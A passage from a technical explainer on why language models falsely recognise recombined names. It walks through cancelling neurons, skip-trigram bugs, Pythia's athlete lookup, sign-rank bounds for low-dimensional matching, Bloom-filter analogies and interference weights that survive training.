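f(Michael) + g(Jordan) = 0

f(Michael) + g(Johnson) = 0

f(DeAndre) + g(Jordan) = 0

The two equations with "Michael" imply that g(Jordan) = g(Johnson), and the two with "Jordan" imply that f(Michael) = f(DeAndre). Therefore f(DeAndre) + g(Johnson) = 0 as well, and the network accepts "DeAndre Johnson" without having learned it.

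The error spreads through chains of known names, each sharing a word with the next. If these chains link every word in a group of first names and surnames to every other, all the first names must have the same score and all the surnames must have the opposite score. As few as 199 known names can link 100 first names and 100 surnames in this way. The network would then accept all 10,000 combinations, including 9,801 that it had never learned.

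Accepting sums close to zero, instead of exactly zero, can fix the example with DeAndre Johnson. If Michael has 0, DeAndre 2, Jordan −1 and Johnson 1, and the network accepts anything from −1 to 1, the three known names are inside the range and "DeAndre Johnson", with 3, is outside it. But no tolerance can fix some other patterns. Suppose three first names and three surnames form six known names, with each word in two of them. Three combinations are left over. If the network rejected all three, at least two would be on the same side of the range, say above it. Swapping the surnames of those two gives two known names whose sums add up to the same total, so at least one of them would also be above the range. The network must therefore either accept an unknown name or reject a known one.

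This makes exact cancellation an unlikely way to recognise people's names in general, since people so often share a first name or surname. It could still work for rare words that occur in only one name. The scores would also have to be precise, because fitting more names into a limited range leaves smaller gaps between scores. When the researchers added random noise to all the weights in their trained two-neuron network, accuracy fell once the noise reached about 10% of the size of each weight. Further training restored accuracy, but this became harder as the noise increased.

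Training reliably found the two-neuron solution when the initial weights encouraged the neurons to signal "not famous". Otherwise, the researchers had to use tricks such as large changes in the learning rate to keep training from getting stuck.

The cancelling method gives only a yes/no answer and loses the person's identity, so the post suggests that larger models may need neurons that add evidence for particular names, as in the six-neuron design. A recogniser like the one in GPT-2 needs only the yes/no answer, provided that other components identify the person. The six-neuron design also has trouble with shared names. If "Michael" belonged to two athletes whose codes differed in two digits, the name would have to connect to five neurons, and the network would accept it with four surnames, two of them wrong. This problem did not arise in the trained network because no two of its eight athletes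 shared a name.

### The same fault in next-word prediction

Elhage and colleagues found a similar fault in models with one layer of attention heads and no neurons. They described the heads' behavior using skip-trigrams, patterns in which an earlier token and the current token together change the probability of the next one. For example, if "keep" appeared earlier and the current token is "in", the next token may be "mind", as in "keep that in mind". If the current token is "at" instead, the next may be "bay".

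A head stores these patterns in two separate parts. If a is the earlier token, b the current one and c the possible next one, the head's effect on c has the form

f₁(a, b) × f₂(a, c)

The head uses f₁ to set how strongly "in" or "at" attends to "keep", and f₂ to set which next tokens "keep" makes more likely. No part of the head depends on the preposition (b) and the next token (c) together. If the head raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". A detector that adds scores might accept only one of two recombined pairs, but this head raises the probability of both because attention weights are never negative.

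Elhage and colleagues frequently saw such bugs in the models' weights, though they slightly cherry-picked the examples they printed. They thought the arrangement's benefits to the model probably outweighed these errors. A head's error needn't reach the model's output, because the model also has a direct path from the current token to the prediction, which could make "bay" more likely after "at" and less likely after "in". Elhage and colleagues expected other components to hide some of these bugs in larger models, but they hadn't measured how much the bugs worsened the models' predictions.

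A later objection is that one-layer models aren't simply sets of skip-trigrams. Elhage and colleagues had acknowledged in a footnote that a head's attention to one token depends on all the others. Because tokens compete for attention in this way, a head can respond to combinations. Suppose a text consists of A or B, then C or D, then Q, and the correct next letter is T after "A C Q" and "B D Q" but F after "A D Q" and "B C Q". Adding separate contributions from the earlier letters can't give the correct letter in all four cases, for the same reason that it can't separate "Michael Jordan" and "Tim Duncan" from "Michael Duncan" and "Tim Jordan".

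Two attention heads can solve the task. When B is present, the first head attends almost entirely to it and adds nothing to the prediction. When B is absent, the head attends to C or D and predicts T or F accordingly. The second head adds nothing when A is present and predicts T or F when B is present. So a list of skip-trigrams can miss what a head does with several tokens at once.

This objection does not rule out the "keep in bay" bug. Other tokens in the text can change how much attention "keep" receives, but any attention it receives still raises both "mind" and "bay".

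### Athletes' names in Pythia

In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) tried to work out how a real language model avoids this problem. They studied how Pythia 2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, recalls whether an athlete plays baseball, basketball or American football. They selected 1,500 athletes for whom the model gave the correct sport a probability above 50%, and noted that this group probably included some athletes whose sport the model had merely guessed.

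Google DeepMind's team found that when an athlete's name has two tokens, the model's first two layers can be simplified to adding a code for the first name to a code for the surname. The codes depend on position, so "Duncan" has a different code as a first name than as a surname. Five layers of neurons, numbered 2 to 6, then convert the sum into a state from which a linear classifier can read the sport. With the rest of the model's early processing removed, this simplified version still gave the right sport for about 86% of the two-token names.

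The proof applies directly to the sum that enters layer 2. No single neuron that takes this sum as input could respond to both Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan without also responding to "Michael Duncan" or "Tim Jordan". A linear classifier trained on the sum got the sport right about half the time, compared with 33% by chance. The team thought it probably beat chance because some names contain a distinctive token that indicates the sport. For the other names, later layers have to combine the two words.

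The simplest hypothesis was that many neurons each do this in one step. A neuron might respond to (Michael OR Tim) AND (Jordan OR Duncan), as in the six-neuron network, and other neurons would cancel out its errors. Google DeepMind's team called this single-step detokenisation. If it were correct, the layers would work independently, since each neuron would read the original words and contribute directly to the answer. But performance dropped significantly when the researchers blocked communication between the layers, especially the output of layer 2.

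Under the hypothesis, the same neurons should also matter for every fact about a person. The researchers chose nine facts about Michael Jordan that the model got right and switched off neurons one at a time. How much a neuron mattered for one fact was almost uncorrelated with how much it mattered for another. The only moderate correlation was between the year he joined the NBA and the year he played in the Olympics, perhaps because both answers are years.

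Their most direct test used a measure called the non-linear excess. For "Michael Jordan", it is

E(Michael Jordan) − E(other first name + Jordan) − E(Michael + other surname) + E(neither name)

where E is the average activation. The value is zero for any component that only adds separate scores. It is positive for an AND and negative for an OR. The neuron with the rule is_Michael + is_Jordan − 1 is an example. Before ReLU, its values for the four cases are 1, 0, 0 and −1, so the excess is 1 − 0 − 0 − 1 = 0. After ReLU they are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the excess is 1. The change reveals that this neuron computes the AND itself, instead of passing on one from an earlier layer.

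The researchers calculated the change for each neuron using all combinations of about 100 first names and 100 surnames. They then compared the neurons' direct contribution to the answer with the total excess that reached it, and found a median ratio of about 23%. Most of the joint information therefore seems to come from ANDs that earlier neurons computed and later ones passed on or developed further. The researchers considered this strong evidence against the single-step hypothesis, but they were wary of relying too much on such a complicated calculation. It involved several subjective choices, although they said the result held when they varied them.

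### Hash and lookup

The alternative hypothesis was that the early layers scramble the sum and the later ones look up the result. A hash function turns similar inputs into outputs that look unrelated. If layers 2 to 4 did something like this, the codes for "Michael Jordan" and "Michael Duncan" would no longer be similar just because the names share a word. A later neuron could then respond to the codes for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan but not to those for recombined names such as Michael Duncan.

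Google DeepMind's team tested several predictions of this hypothesis:

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| A classifier can't read the sport during the hashing layers, and accuracy then jumps | Accuracy rose fairly smoothly, with a larger increase between layers 4 and 5 |
| Early layers treat known and unknown names alike | Known names produced larger outputs, even in layer 1 |
| Early layers make the state for a name less like a sum of its parts | They did |

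To test the last prediction, the researchers swapped the surnames of two known names. If a layer's output is additive, the average output for "Michael Jordan" and "Tim Duncan" is the same as for "Michael Duncan" and "Tim Jordan". The researchers measured the distance between these two averages and divided it by the distance obtained with arbitrary unknown names. A result of 0 means that the layer is fully additive, and 1 means that the shared words make no difference.

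Most layers scored between 0.6 and 0.7. Any layer with non-linear neurons should break additivity to some extent, so the researchers also tried randomly shuffled weights, which scored only 0.2 to 0.4. Training had apparently made the layers better at separating names that share words. The change was smaller in the residual stream, which still contains the original sum. The score there rose from about 0.3 after layer 2 to 0.5 after layer 6, so the shared words still had considerable influence. Swapping the surnames of unknown names gave similar results, as expected if the layers are hashing, since hashing should work equally well on any name.

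The strong version of the hypothesis, that the early layers contain no information about which names are real, is therefore false. The researchers thought a weaker version might be partly true, in which the early layers mostly scramble names but also pick up some information about the sport. They admitted that this version was extremely hard to disprove.

One piece of evidence for a lookup stage was a neuron in layer 5 that responded more to baseball players than to other athletes. Given a random baseball player and a random other athlete, it was more active for the baseball player about 89% of the time. Switching it off made the model noticeably worse at predicting baseball. The neuron partly strengthened information that earlier layers had already found, but it still reached 83% when the researchers removed the directions that carried this information most clearly. It also responded to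 the "External" in "External Links", so it wasn't purely a baseball neuron.

The larger outputs for known names bear most directly on spurious recognition. The unknown names were recombined from the data by pairing every one-token first name with every one-token surname. A few may have belonged to real people, but spot checks with Google suggested that this wouldn't affect the result much. So Pythia 2.8B distinguishes known from recombined names to some extent as early as layer 1. That layer wasn't needed to look up the sport, but it seemed to help later attention heads detect whether the name belonged to an athlete. However, a difference in typical size doesn't give a false-positive rate, because individual recombined names may still produce outputs as large as those for known names.

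The researchers said they had mostly failed in their main goal, which was to explain the lookup neuron by neuron. Later work has instead built layers of neurons, also called MLPs, that store facts. Hazy Research's *Our In-House Recipe for Juicy, Fact-Stuffed MLPs* (2025) describes a method for choosing the weights, with a proof that the layer returns the right facts. Transformers can learn to use these layers. The same group's *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (2026) describes such a layer as a soft lookup, which compares its input with stored keys and returns a sum of the stored values, weighted toward the closest matches.

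A small calculation shows how this could separate known from recombined names. Suppose the layer has stored "Michael Jordan" and "Tim Duncan", and similarity is the number of words that the input shares with a key. The totals are:

| Input | Similarities added as they are | Squared first | Cubed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | 2 + 0 = 2 | 4 + 0 = 4 | 8 + 0 = 8 |
| Michael Duncan | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 |

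Adding the similarities unchanged gives both inputs the same total, as the proof would suggest. Squaring or cubing them first gives one complete match a higher total than two half matches. How steep the function needs to be depends on how common the words are. If ten stored names contained "Michael" and ten others contained "Duncan", the unknown name "Michael Duncan" would total 20 under any of these rules. A stored name whose words appeared in no other name would total only 4 with squares and 8 with cubes. It would need the fifth power, which gives 32, to exceed the unknown name's total.

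## How a small matching matrix produces accidental matches

Head 7, which does the matching in the GPT-2 detector, has to score about 2.5 billion ordered pairs of tokens, but its queries and keys have only 64 numbers each. A surname's scores with 64 first names whose keys are linearly independent determine its query, and the query determines its scores with the other 50,193 tokens in the vocabulary. Training therefore can't set each score separately, and raising one pair's score usually changes others.

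Head 7 has even less freedom than this suggests. It computes all its queries and keys from the tokens' 768-number codes, using two matrices with 49,152 weights each. The rest of the model uses the same codes, so training can't rearrange them to suit head 7 alone.

### Scores from random directions

Suppose every first name has a key of length 1 pointing in a random direction in 64 dimensions, and a surname's query is the sum of the keys of its m known first names. The surname then scores about 1 with each known first name, because a key's dot product with itself is 1 and the other m − 1 keys add only noise.

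With any other first name, the whole score is noise. The dot product of two random directions behaves like one coordinate of a random unit vector. The squares of the vector's 64 coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/64 and a typical coordinate has a size of about 1/8. The sum of m such dot products has a standard deviation of √m/8.

With four known first names (m = 4), accidental scores have a standard deviation of only 0.25, but the head compares the surname with the whole vocabulary. The largest of 50,000 values from a bell curve is typically about 4.2 standard deviations above the mean, so the largest accidental score reaches 1, the score of a true match, when m is close to 4.

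| Known first names (m) | Standard deviation of accidental scores | Largest of 50,000 | Expected number above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.53 | almost none |
| 4 | 0.25 | 1.05 | 2 |
| 9 | 0.38 | 1.58 | 190 |
| 16 | 0.50 | 2.10 | 1,100 |

Making the query longer doesn't help, because true and accidental scores grow together. A higher cut-off doesn't help much either, because it also rejects known names, whose scores vary around 1.

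In GPT-2, the matching step kept an average of 20 first tokens for each second token. In the example with m = 4, a cut-off of about 0.84 would let through 20 accidental matches and roughly three of the four known first names. Most of the accepted pairs would be false, which is compatible with the nonsense that the list's author found after this step.

Training can do better than this example by adjusting a query to avoid wrong first names that often appear nearby in text, and by giving words like "of" and "the" keys that score badly with every surname. But GPT-2's token codes aren't random, and words with similar codes are harder to separate than the example assumes. The table therefore shows how accidental matches can arise without serving any purpose, but it doesn't measure head 7 or set a limit on how well the head can perform. These matches are a kind of interference weight, a connection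 that exists only because many names share limited space.

### Why three dimensions can be enough

It is tempting to conclude that 64 dimensions are too few for 50,000 names and that errors are unavoidable, but this doesn't follow. Number the known pairs, and let s be the number of the surname and t the number of the first name. Now use the score

−(s − t)² = (−s²)(1) + (2s)(t) + (1)(−t²)

In each of the three products, one factor depends only on the surname and the other only on the first name. The score is therefore the dot product of a three-number query, (−s², 2s, 1), and a three-number key, (1, t, −t²). It is 0 for a known pair and −1 or lower for any other. If Michael and Jordan are number 1 and Tim and Duncan are number 2, "Michael Duncan" scores −1, so a cut-off of −0.5 rejects it. The two-neuron cancelling network uses the same idea.

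This works for a list of any length, as long as no word appears in two names. The sign rank of a list is the smallest number of dimensions in which every known pair can score above zero and every other pair below zero. For lists with shared words, *Sign rank versus VC dimension* (Alon, Moran and Yehudayoff, 2015) gives a general bound that goes back to work by Alon, Frankl and Rödl in 1985. If no surname has more than m known first names, the sign rank is at most 2m + 1.

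We can number the first names 1, 2, 3 and so on, and give each surname a curve that is above zero at its known first names and below zero at all the others. The curve needs to cross zero at most twice for each of the m known first names, so a polynomial of degree 2m is enough. Its 2m + 1 coefficients form the surname's query, and the key of first name number t is (1, t, t², …, t²ᵐ).

By this bound, 64 dimensions could separate any list in which no surname has more than 31 known first names. First names need no such limit, so "Michael" could still belong to thousands of surnames. Alon and colleagues also prove that a one-to-one list of four or more pairs has a sign rank of at least three. This minimum assumes a cut-off at zero. With a higher cut-off, two dimensions are enough if the two words of each pair share a point on a circle.

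### Margin, precision and training

These constructions separate the pairs correctly, but only by a tiny margin. Suppose all vectors have length 1, and 50,000 known pairs sit at equal intervals around a circle, with the first name and surname of each pair at the same point. A known pair scores 1, and the nearest wrong pair scores about 0.999999992. Ordinary 32-bit numbers just below 1 are about 0.00000006 apart, so a computer using them would round the difference away. Even with exact arithmetic, the head would have to multiply its scores by about 500 million to make these two differ by 4.

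In *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) study how this gap depends on the number of dimensions. They analyze search engines that match queries to documents, but the same mathematics applies here. They define the margin as the amount by which every correct pair must score above zero and every wrong pair below zero, when all vectors have length 1.

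With four known first names per surname, the polynomial construction uses nine dimensions. For 50,000 first names, its formula guarantees only that the margin is at least about 6 × 10⁻⁴¹, though a better arrangement in nine dimensions may exist. A second construction uses 56 dimensions and guarantees a margin of about 0.00004 for 50,000 first names and 50,000 surnames. It gives each first name a random direction in ten dimensions and builds the key from the products of that direction's coordinates. The score depends on how much of the direction lies within the space spanned by the surname's known first names, and a known first name's direction lies entirely within it.

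A comfortable margin needs more dimensions. With unlimited dimensions, any list with m known first names per surname allows a margin of at least about 1/(2√m). Bangachev and colleagues prove that a number of dimensions proportional to m log n, where n is the number of first names, is enough to get close to this margin. The theorem doesn't give a constant that would settle whether 64 dimensions are enough for a particular list. In the random-direction example, keeping the largest accidental score below half of a true one takes about 70m dimensions, so 64 is roughly enough when each surname has one known first name.

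Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, prove a lower limit on the number of dimensions needed when every possible set of a given size must have a query that picks it out. Their formula gives a minimum of 73 dimensions for picking out every set of 20 words from 50,000 with a margin of 0.1. A recogniser only has to handle the sets of first names that go with real surnames, so it may need fewer.

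Weller and colleagues trained the vectors directly, without a language model, on a task in which every pair of documents was the right answer to one query. With 100 documents, training needed more than 18 dimensions, although their formula required only four. The curve they fitted to their results would put the limit for 64 dimensions at about 1,400 documents.

Bangachev and colleagues ran the same kind of experiment and found that much of this limit came from the training objective. Weller and colleagues had used InfoNCE, which compares documents with one another for each query. A sigmoid-based objective, which scores each query-document pair separately, separated the documents in close to five dimensions, the theoretical minimum, almost regardless of their number, and with larger margins.

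Neither experiment shows what head 7 can achieve, because next-token prediction rewards a correct match only indirectly, through its effect on later predictions, and the head's vectors can't be set freely. But the experiments and the proofs do show that low rank alone doesn't force a matrix to make errors. The limiting factors are the size of the margin, the numerical precision needed to use a small margin, and whether training finds a good arrangement of the vectors.

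### Bloom filters

Computer scientists have long accepted false matches in exchange for saving memory. The Bloom filter, which Burton Bloom introduced in 1970, is a compact way to test whether an item belongs to a set. It starts as a row of B bits, all set to 0. To add an item, the program applies h hash functions to it, each giving a seemingly random position in the row, and sets the bits at those positions to 1. To test an item, the program checks whether all the item's positions contain a 1.

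An item that the program has added always passes. Another item passes if the stored items happen to have set all its bits. With n stored items, the chance of this is about

p ≈ (1 − e^(−hn/B))^h

A filter with 1,000 bits and seven hash functions accepts about 0.8% of unknown names when it holds 100 names, 14% when it holds 200, and 64% when it holds 400.

Better designs can use less memory, but there is a minimum. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (Guo and Li, 2026) considers sets that are very small compared with the number of possible items. For such sets, a filter that accepts every stored item and a share p of the others needs at least about log₂(1/p) bits per stored item. When p is 0.8%, that is 6.9 bits, while the Bloom filter above uses 10 bits per name to store 100 names.

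Guo and Li show that if a model has too little memory and training penalises confident mistakes in the standard way, the best strategy is to give all known items the same high confidence, give some unknown items exactly that confidence too, and give the rest zero. This uses the memory better than giving doubtful names a middling score, but no cut-off can then remove the false items without also removing the known ones. Guo and Li also trained small transformers to recognise 15,145 random strings of letters, and a noticeable share of unknown strings received scores as high as those of known strings.

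Those transformers stored close to 2 bits per parameter. If head 7's two matching matrices did the same, they would hold about 200,000 bits. Rejecting all but one in 2,500 unknown pairs takes 11.3 bits per known pair, so the matrices would have room for about 17,000 known pairs. This is only a rough illustration, and the true capacity could be much higher, because real names are more predictable than random strings and the token codes also store information.

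A Bloom filter is also a poor comparison for recombined pairs. A normal Bloom filter hashes the whole name, so "Michael Duncan" is no more likely to pass than any other unknown name. Guo and Li's theory also treats all unknown items the same way. Recombined pairs are at special risk of false recognition because the model scores the two words separately, and limited memory adds accidental matches.

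### Heads that detect repeated tokens

*The Anxiety of Influence* (Balogh, 2026), a February preprint, applies the Bloom filter formula to four attention heads in GPT-2 small that seem to test whether the current token has already appeared in the text. L0H1 and L0H5 (heads 1 and 5 of the first layer) are the duplicate-token heads that feed neuron 0.2946. The other two candidates are L1H11 in the second layer and L3H0 in the fourth.

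For the main test, Balogh kept the text at 200 tokens and varied how many different tokens came before a new one, filling the remaining positions with padding. He counted a false positive when the new token put more than 0.1 of its attention on the earlier ones.

| Different earlier tokens | L0H1 | L0H5 | L1H11 | L3H0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.3% | 0.0% | 62.7% | 100% |
| 20 | 1.3% | 0.0% | 97.3% | 100% |
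| 50 | 1.3% | 0.0% | 100% | 100% |
| 100 | 3.3% | 0.0% | 100% | 100% |
| 180 | 4.0% | 0.7% | 100% | 100% |

Balogh reclassified L3H0, which had originally looked like the best example of a Bloom filter, because it attends to earlier text whether or not that text contains the current token. In an earlier version of the experiment, the text became longer as the number of different tokens increased. L3H0's false positives then followed the Bloom filter formula closely, with a fitted size of 59 bits, near the head's 64 dimensions. The pattern disappeared once the text length was fixed.

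L1H11's results still fit the formula almost perfectly, but this is weak evidence that the head works like a Bloom filter. Three of the five points in the fit are at 100%, so the formula's two adjustable numbers have to match only two informative points. One of the adjustable numbers, the number of hash functions, came out at 0.86, and a real Bloom filter can't have fewer than one. Ordinary heads that Balogh used for comparison also scored 100% throughout, so a high score doesn't show that a head tests membership. The control may also have left another problem, because inputs with more different tokens had less padding. That alone could have led a head that spread its attention widely to give the earlier tokens a larger share.

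L0H1 and L0H5 do much better than a 64-bit filter, which by the formula would accept more than 94% of new tokens after storing 180. This is probably partly because an attention head keeps a separate key for every earlier token instead of merging them into one row of bits. Their task is also easier than head 7's because each token only has to match itself, as in the random-direction example with m = 1, where even the largest accidental score is only about half of a true one.

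The errors of L0H5 and L0H1 depend on how similar the words' codes are. Balogh replaced repeated words with others whose codes had varying similarity to the original's. At a cosine similarity of 0.9, where 1 means that two codes point in the same direction, L0H5 responded falsely to 37% of the replacements and L0H1 to 58%. At 0.4, neither head responded falsely. If head 7 behaves the same way, a surname should be most likely to match first names whose codes resemble those of its real partners, though nobody has tested this.

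The study has a single author and infers what the heads do from their attention patterns, without tracing the mechanism through their weights. It also concerns whether something has already appeared in the current text, rather than whether the model learned it during training. A head that detects repetition should respond to the second "Kong" in a text that mentions "Marshall Kong" twice, just as it would for two mentions of Hong Kong.

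### Many two-word tests with few neurons

Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained a small network to compute the AND of every pair of 100 inputs, a total of 4,950 joint tests. The network usually had three active inputs at a time and 1,000 neurons, too few to give each test its own.

Theoretical designs for this task typically connect each neuron to only a few inputs, but the trained network used every neuron to test every pair. Each neuron gave each input a weight of about 0.1 or −0.25, in no apparent pattern. To test a pair, the network added the outputs of neurons that gave both inputs the same weight and subtracted the outputs of those that gave them different weights. The two groups cancelled out if only one input was active, but if both were, the neurons with two positive weights responded most strongly and the total was positive. Other active inputs added noise, which the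 network reduced by averaging over many neurons.

This method worked only when few inputs were active at once. With about ten or more active inputs, training began to produce worse solutions, especially in networks with no more neurons than inputs. One of these solutions scored the two inputs separately, adding them and multiplying the result by 0.4.

Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, found a different arrangement in small networks trained on logical formulas. Each AND had its own set of neurons, all of which computed it. The sets overlapped, as in the handcrafted network for eight athletes, so the ANDs interfered with one another. As the formulas grew, the networks ran out of suitable sets and accuracy broke down. Training didn't seem to find another method. The tasks may explain part of the difference from Newgas's result,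 since Adler and colleagues' networks had to compute only particular combinations, not every possible pair.

Using fewer neurons doesn't remove the need for memory. Newgas cites a construction by Adler and Shavit in which the number of neurons grows roughly as the square root of the number of ANDs, but the number of parameters grows roughly in proportion to the number of ANDs. Newgas's own network could work with 1,000 neurons partly because it had 1,000 separate weights for reading out each pair.

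## Why training leaves the errors in place

With different weights, head 7 might reject "Marshall Kong" and still recognise "Hong Kong", but training would have to find those weights. Training adjusts a model's weights to improve its predictions on the training text. *localising recognition* attributes the false entries to the fact that most token pairs never occur in that text, so rejecting them doesn't improve the predictions. This explains some errors well, but others persist on inputs that are common in the text.

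### What a repair is worth

Training reduces the average loss over the training text,

L = Σ f(x) ℓ(x)

where f(x) is the frequency of input x and ℓ(x) is the loss on that input. The loss on a token is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Its unit is the nat. One nat corresponds to a factor of about 2.7 in probability, so a model that gives the right token a probability of 37% loses one nat, and a model that is certain and right loses nothing.

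To adjust the weights, the training program computes a gradient, which is a sum weighted by how often each input occurs in the training data. An input that never occurs contributes nothing to this sum, and a very rare one contributes so little that other inputs easily outweigh it.

Suppose that a recogniser wrongly accepts a recombined pair that occurs about once in ten billion tokens (a frequency of 10⁻¹⁰), and that the error adds 5 nats to the loss each time. Repairing an error this large could raise the probability of the right next token from 0.5% to 74%, but it would lower the average loss by only 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ nats because the pair is so rare. The recogniser also uses the same weights for other pairs. If the repair adds 0.01 nats to the loss on a known pair with a frequency of 10⁻⁷ (a drop in probability from 50% to 49.5%, say), it raises the average loss by 10⁻⁹ nats, which is twice the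 reduction. The repair would lower the average loss overall if the false pair were more than twice as common, or if the side effect were less than half as large.

These numbers are invented, and 5 nats is a high estimate. A false recognition raises GPT-2's loss only if it makes a later prediction worse.

The score of a pair that never occurs can still change during training. When training strengthens the match between "Hong" and "Kong", it usually moves the score of "Marshall" with "Kong" too. That score may go up or down, and no training example will correct it if it ends up too high. Weight decay, a common rule that steadily shrinks a model's weights, doesn't help much, because it can't act on the score of one pair alone.

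### Absent inputs and trade-offs

An error can survive training because the input that triggers it never occurs there, so no example corrects it. An error can also survive on common inputs, where it does harm, if the weights that cause it help more on other inputs. The two cases are easy to confuse because both leave the model with connections that make no sense. Suitable training examples could correct the first kind of error, but the second would probably remain until the model had more capacity.

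The mathematics allows harmful connections to remain even after training has finished. Let U_ij be the effective connection from feature i to feature j. The model doesn't store U_ij as a separate number. It results from multiplying matrices of weights, and each weight θ affects many connections at once. If changing the weights slightly can no longer reduce the loss, then for every θ

Σ (∂L/∂U_ij)(∂U_ij/∂θ) = 0

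Only the sum has to be zero, so one connection can raise the loss as long as the other terms balance it. If a pair never occurs within head 7's reach, ∂L/∂U_ij is zero whatever the pair's matching score U_ij is.

### Interference weights in a toy model

*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) studies harmful and useless connections in networks so small that we know what every connection should be. The simplest network compresses 100 features into 20 dimensions with a matrix W and then approximately reconstructs them. Its effective connections are the entries of WᵀW. Each feature should connect only to itself, so any connection between two different features is interference.

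When the researchers trained a second copy from a different random start, the useful connections matched across the two copies, but the interference weights were unrelated. With longer training, the interference weights became more orderly but still differed between copies. So chance seems to largely determine which features interfere with each other.

A connection's size doesn't reliably show whether it is interference. In a more complicated network, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, useful and interfering connections overlapped in size. The researchers had to search for settings that produced this overlap, and did so because they had seen something similar in a language model. They suggest defining interference instead as either the difference between a connection and its ideal value, or any connection whose removal doesn't make the loss worse.

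One of their variations is close to the problem of absent pairs. It has two sets of 100 features, and every input contains two features from the same set, never one from each. The connections between the sets varied more than those within a set, and some were very large and negative. This is probably because the network applies ReLU to its outputs, which turns negative values into zero. When i and j come from different sets, j should be zero whenever i is present, so a negative connection from i to j does no harm. If an input mixed the sets, a large negative connection could wipe out one of the features, and nothing in training would have discouraged this error.

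Olah and colleagues call their note very preliminary and ask readers to treat all its claims with low confidence.

### A connection that is always wrong

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for the same thing in a model trained on real text. Their transformer has one layer, 2.9 million parameters and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. They replaced its neurons with 4,096 features from a transcoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder but imitates what a layer of neurons does. They multiplied out the weights to get about 331 million effective connections between tokens, positions, features and outputs, or more than 100 for each parameter in the original model.

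They scored these connections in two ways. A connection's effectiveness is how much its removal would change the model's predicted probabilities, for better or worse. Its helpfulness is how much its removal would raise the average loss, so a harmful connection has negative helpfulness. For a direct connection of strength w from the current token to a possible next token j, the effectiveness is

½ w² E[s² p_j(1 − p_j)]

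where s is 1 if the connection's source is the current token and 0 if not, p_j is the model's probability for j, and E is the average over the text. A large connection therefore has little effect if its source is rare, or if the rest of the model keeps p_j close to zero whenever the source appears.

Their main example comes from the word "ACETYLCHOLINE". After the token "IN", the model should predict "E", but the largest direct connection from "IN" favours "utions". In the entire training text, "utions" never follows "IN". Each time "IN" occurs, removing the connection would therefore change the loss by

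ln(1 − p_j(1 − e^(−w)))

which is negative for any positive w. The connection always makes the loss worse, but only slightly. If the model gave "utions" a probability of one in a million, for example, the harm would be at most about a millionth of a nat per occurrence. Other parts of the model outvote this connection, and its effectiveness is about a thousand times lower than that of the most effective connections from "IN".

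The model often receives "IN" as input, and each time it wastes a little probability on "utions", which never follows "IN" in the text. Training therefore pushes against the connection, so its persistence is evidence for a trade-off. "Marshall Kong" is different if the name never occurs in training, because the recogniser then never receives the input that sets it off.

Most connections in the model have little effect on its loss. Removing the least effective 70% raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. The trained model's loss is 3.38 nats per token, while guessing uniformly among the 4,096 tokens gives a loss of 8.32. In a sample of 1,111 connections, the most effective ones were helpful, and within each of six types they were at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Moderately effective connections included both helpful and harmful ones. In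 a separate random sample of 7,765, the total harm from harmful connections was about 8% of the total benefit from helpful ones.

These results show that harmful connections can survive in a trained language model, even on common inputs, as long as the harm is small. Turner and colleagues plausibly attribute these connections to a lack of space, but they didn't train a wider model to see whether the "utions" connection would disappear. They also trained their model on only about 98 million tokens, and its loss was still falling when they stopped. Longer training might have removed some of the harmful connections.

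Both of the study's scores are averages over text, so they can't reflect errors on inputs that the text doesn't contain. About 16 million connections, or 5%, had no measured effect over 537 million tokens, and some of these might matter on unusual inputs. Turner and colleagues also cite earlier work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much larger Anthropic model, in which many connections joined features that were never active together over millions of tokens.

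### New names are common as a class

The rarity argument applies less well to people's names. A particular combination of a common first name and a common surname may be very rare, but text often mentions people the model hasn't encountered before. Suppose that a million recombined names each have a frequency of 10⁻¹⁰. Their combined frequency is 10⁻⁴, a thousand times that of the known pair in the earlier example. A single change to the weights that lowered the loss by 0.01 nats on all of them would lower the average loss even if it raised the loss by 0.01 nats on several hundred such known pairs.

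A method devised by Alan Turing could estimate how often new names appear in real text. It uses the share of items in a sample that have appeared exactly once as an estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. If 20% of the name mentions in a text are of names that occur only once, about 20% of the mentions in further text of the same kind should be of new names.

So training does discourage false names overall. Yet *Enumerating objects a model knows using entity detection* reports that false names are a common error, with roughly five first names accepted for each famous surname. These facts are compatible because even a low error rate can produce several false names per surname. If there were 1,000 possible first names and only one of the five accepted were real, the detector would be accepting four of the 999 wrong names, a false-positive rate of 0.4%. Training might have eliminated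 nearly all the false names and still left more false names than real ones on the list.

The combined training pressure from many recombined names also works best on what those names have in common. It can reduce how much first names contribute to the neuron, make the neuron harder to activate, or weaken head 7's typical match between unrelated words. But a pair that happens to have an unusually high matching score may need its own correction, and that pair is still rare in the training data.

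Besides rarity, these errors may survive because a false signal in the first layer does very little harm. Many sentences continue in much the same way after "Michael Duncan" as after "Michael Jordan", with a verb or a comma, so mistaking an unfamiliar name for a familiar one may barely affect the next prediction. Training would then do little to correct the error, even if the misrecognized name were fairly common.

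Later layers might also correct the error. If they corrected it perfectly, the error would not affect the output, so training would not remove it from the first layer. Other parts of the model outweigh the "utions" connection in a similar way, but nobody has tested whether later layers correct GPT-2's false names.

Counting names in OpenWebText could help to separate these explanations. If the errors persist because the names are rare, the false names that the neuron accepts should appear less often than the recombined names it rejects, after matching the two groups for how common their first names and surnames are. If false recognition does no harm, or if later layers always correct it, there is no reason to expect this difference.

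### Confidence about people the model has never met

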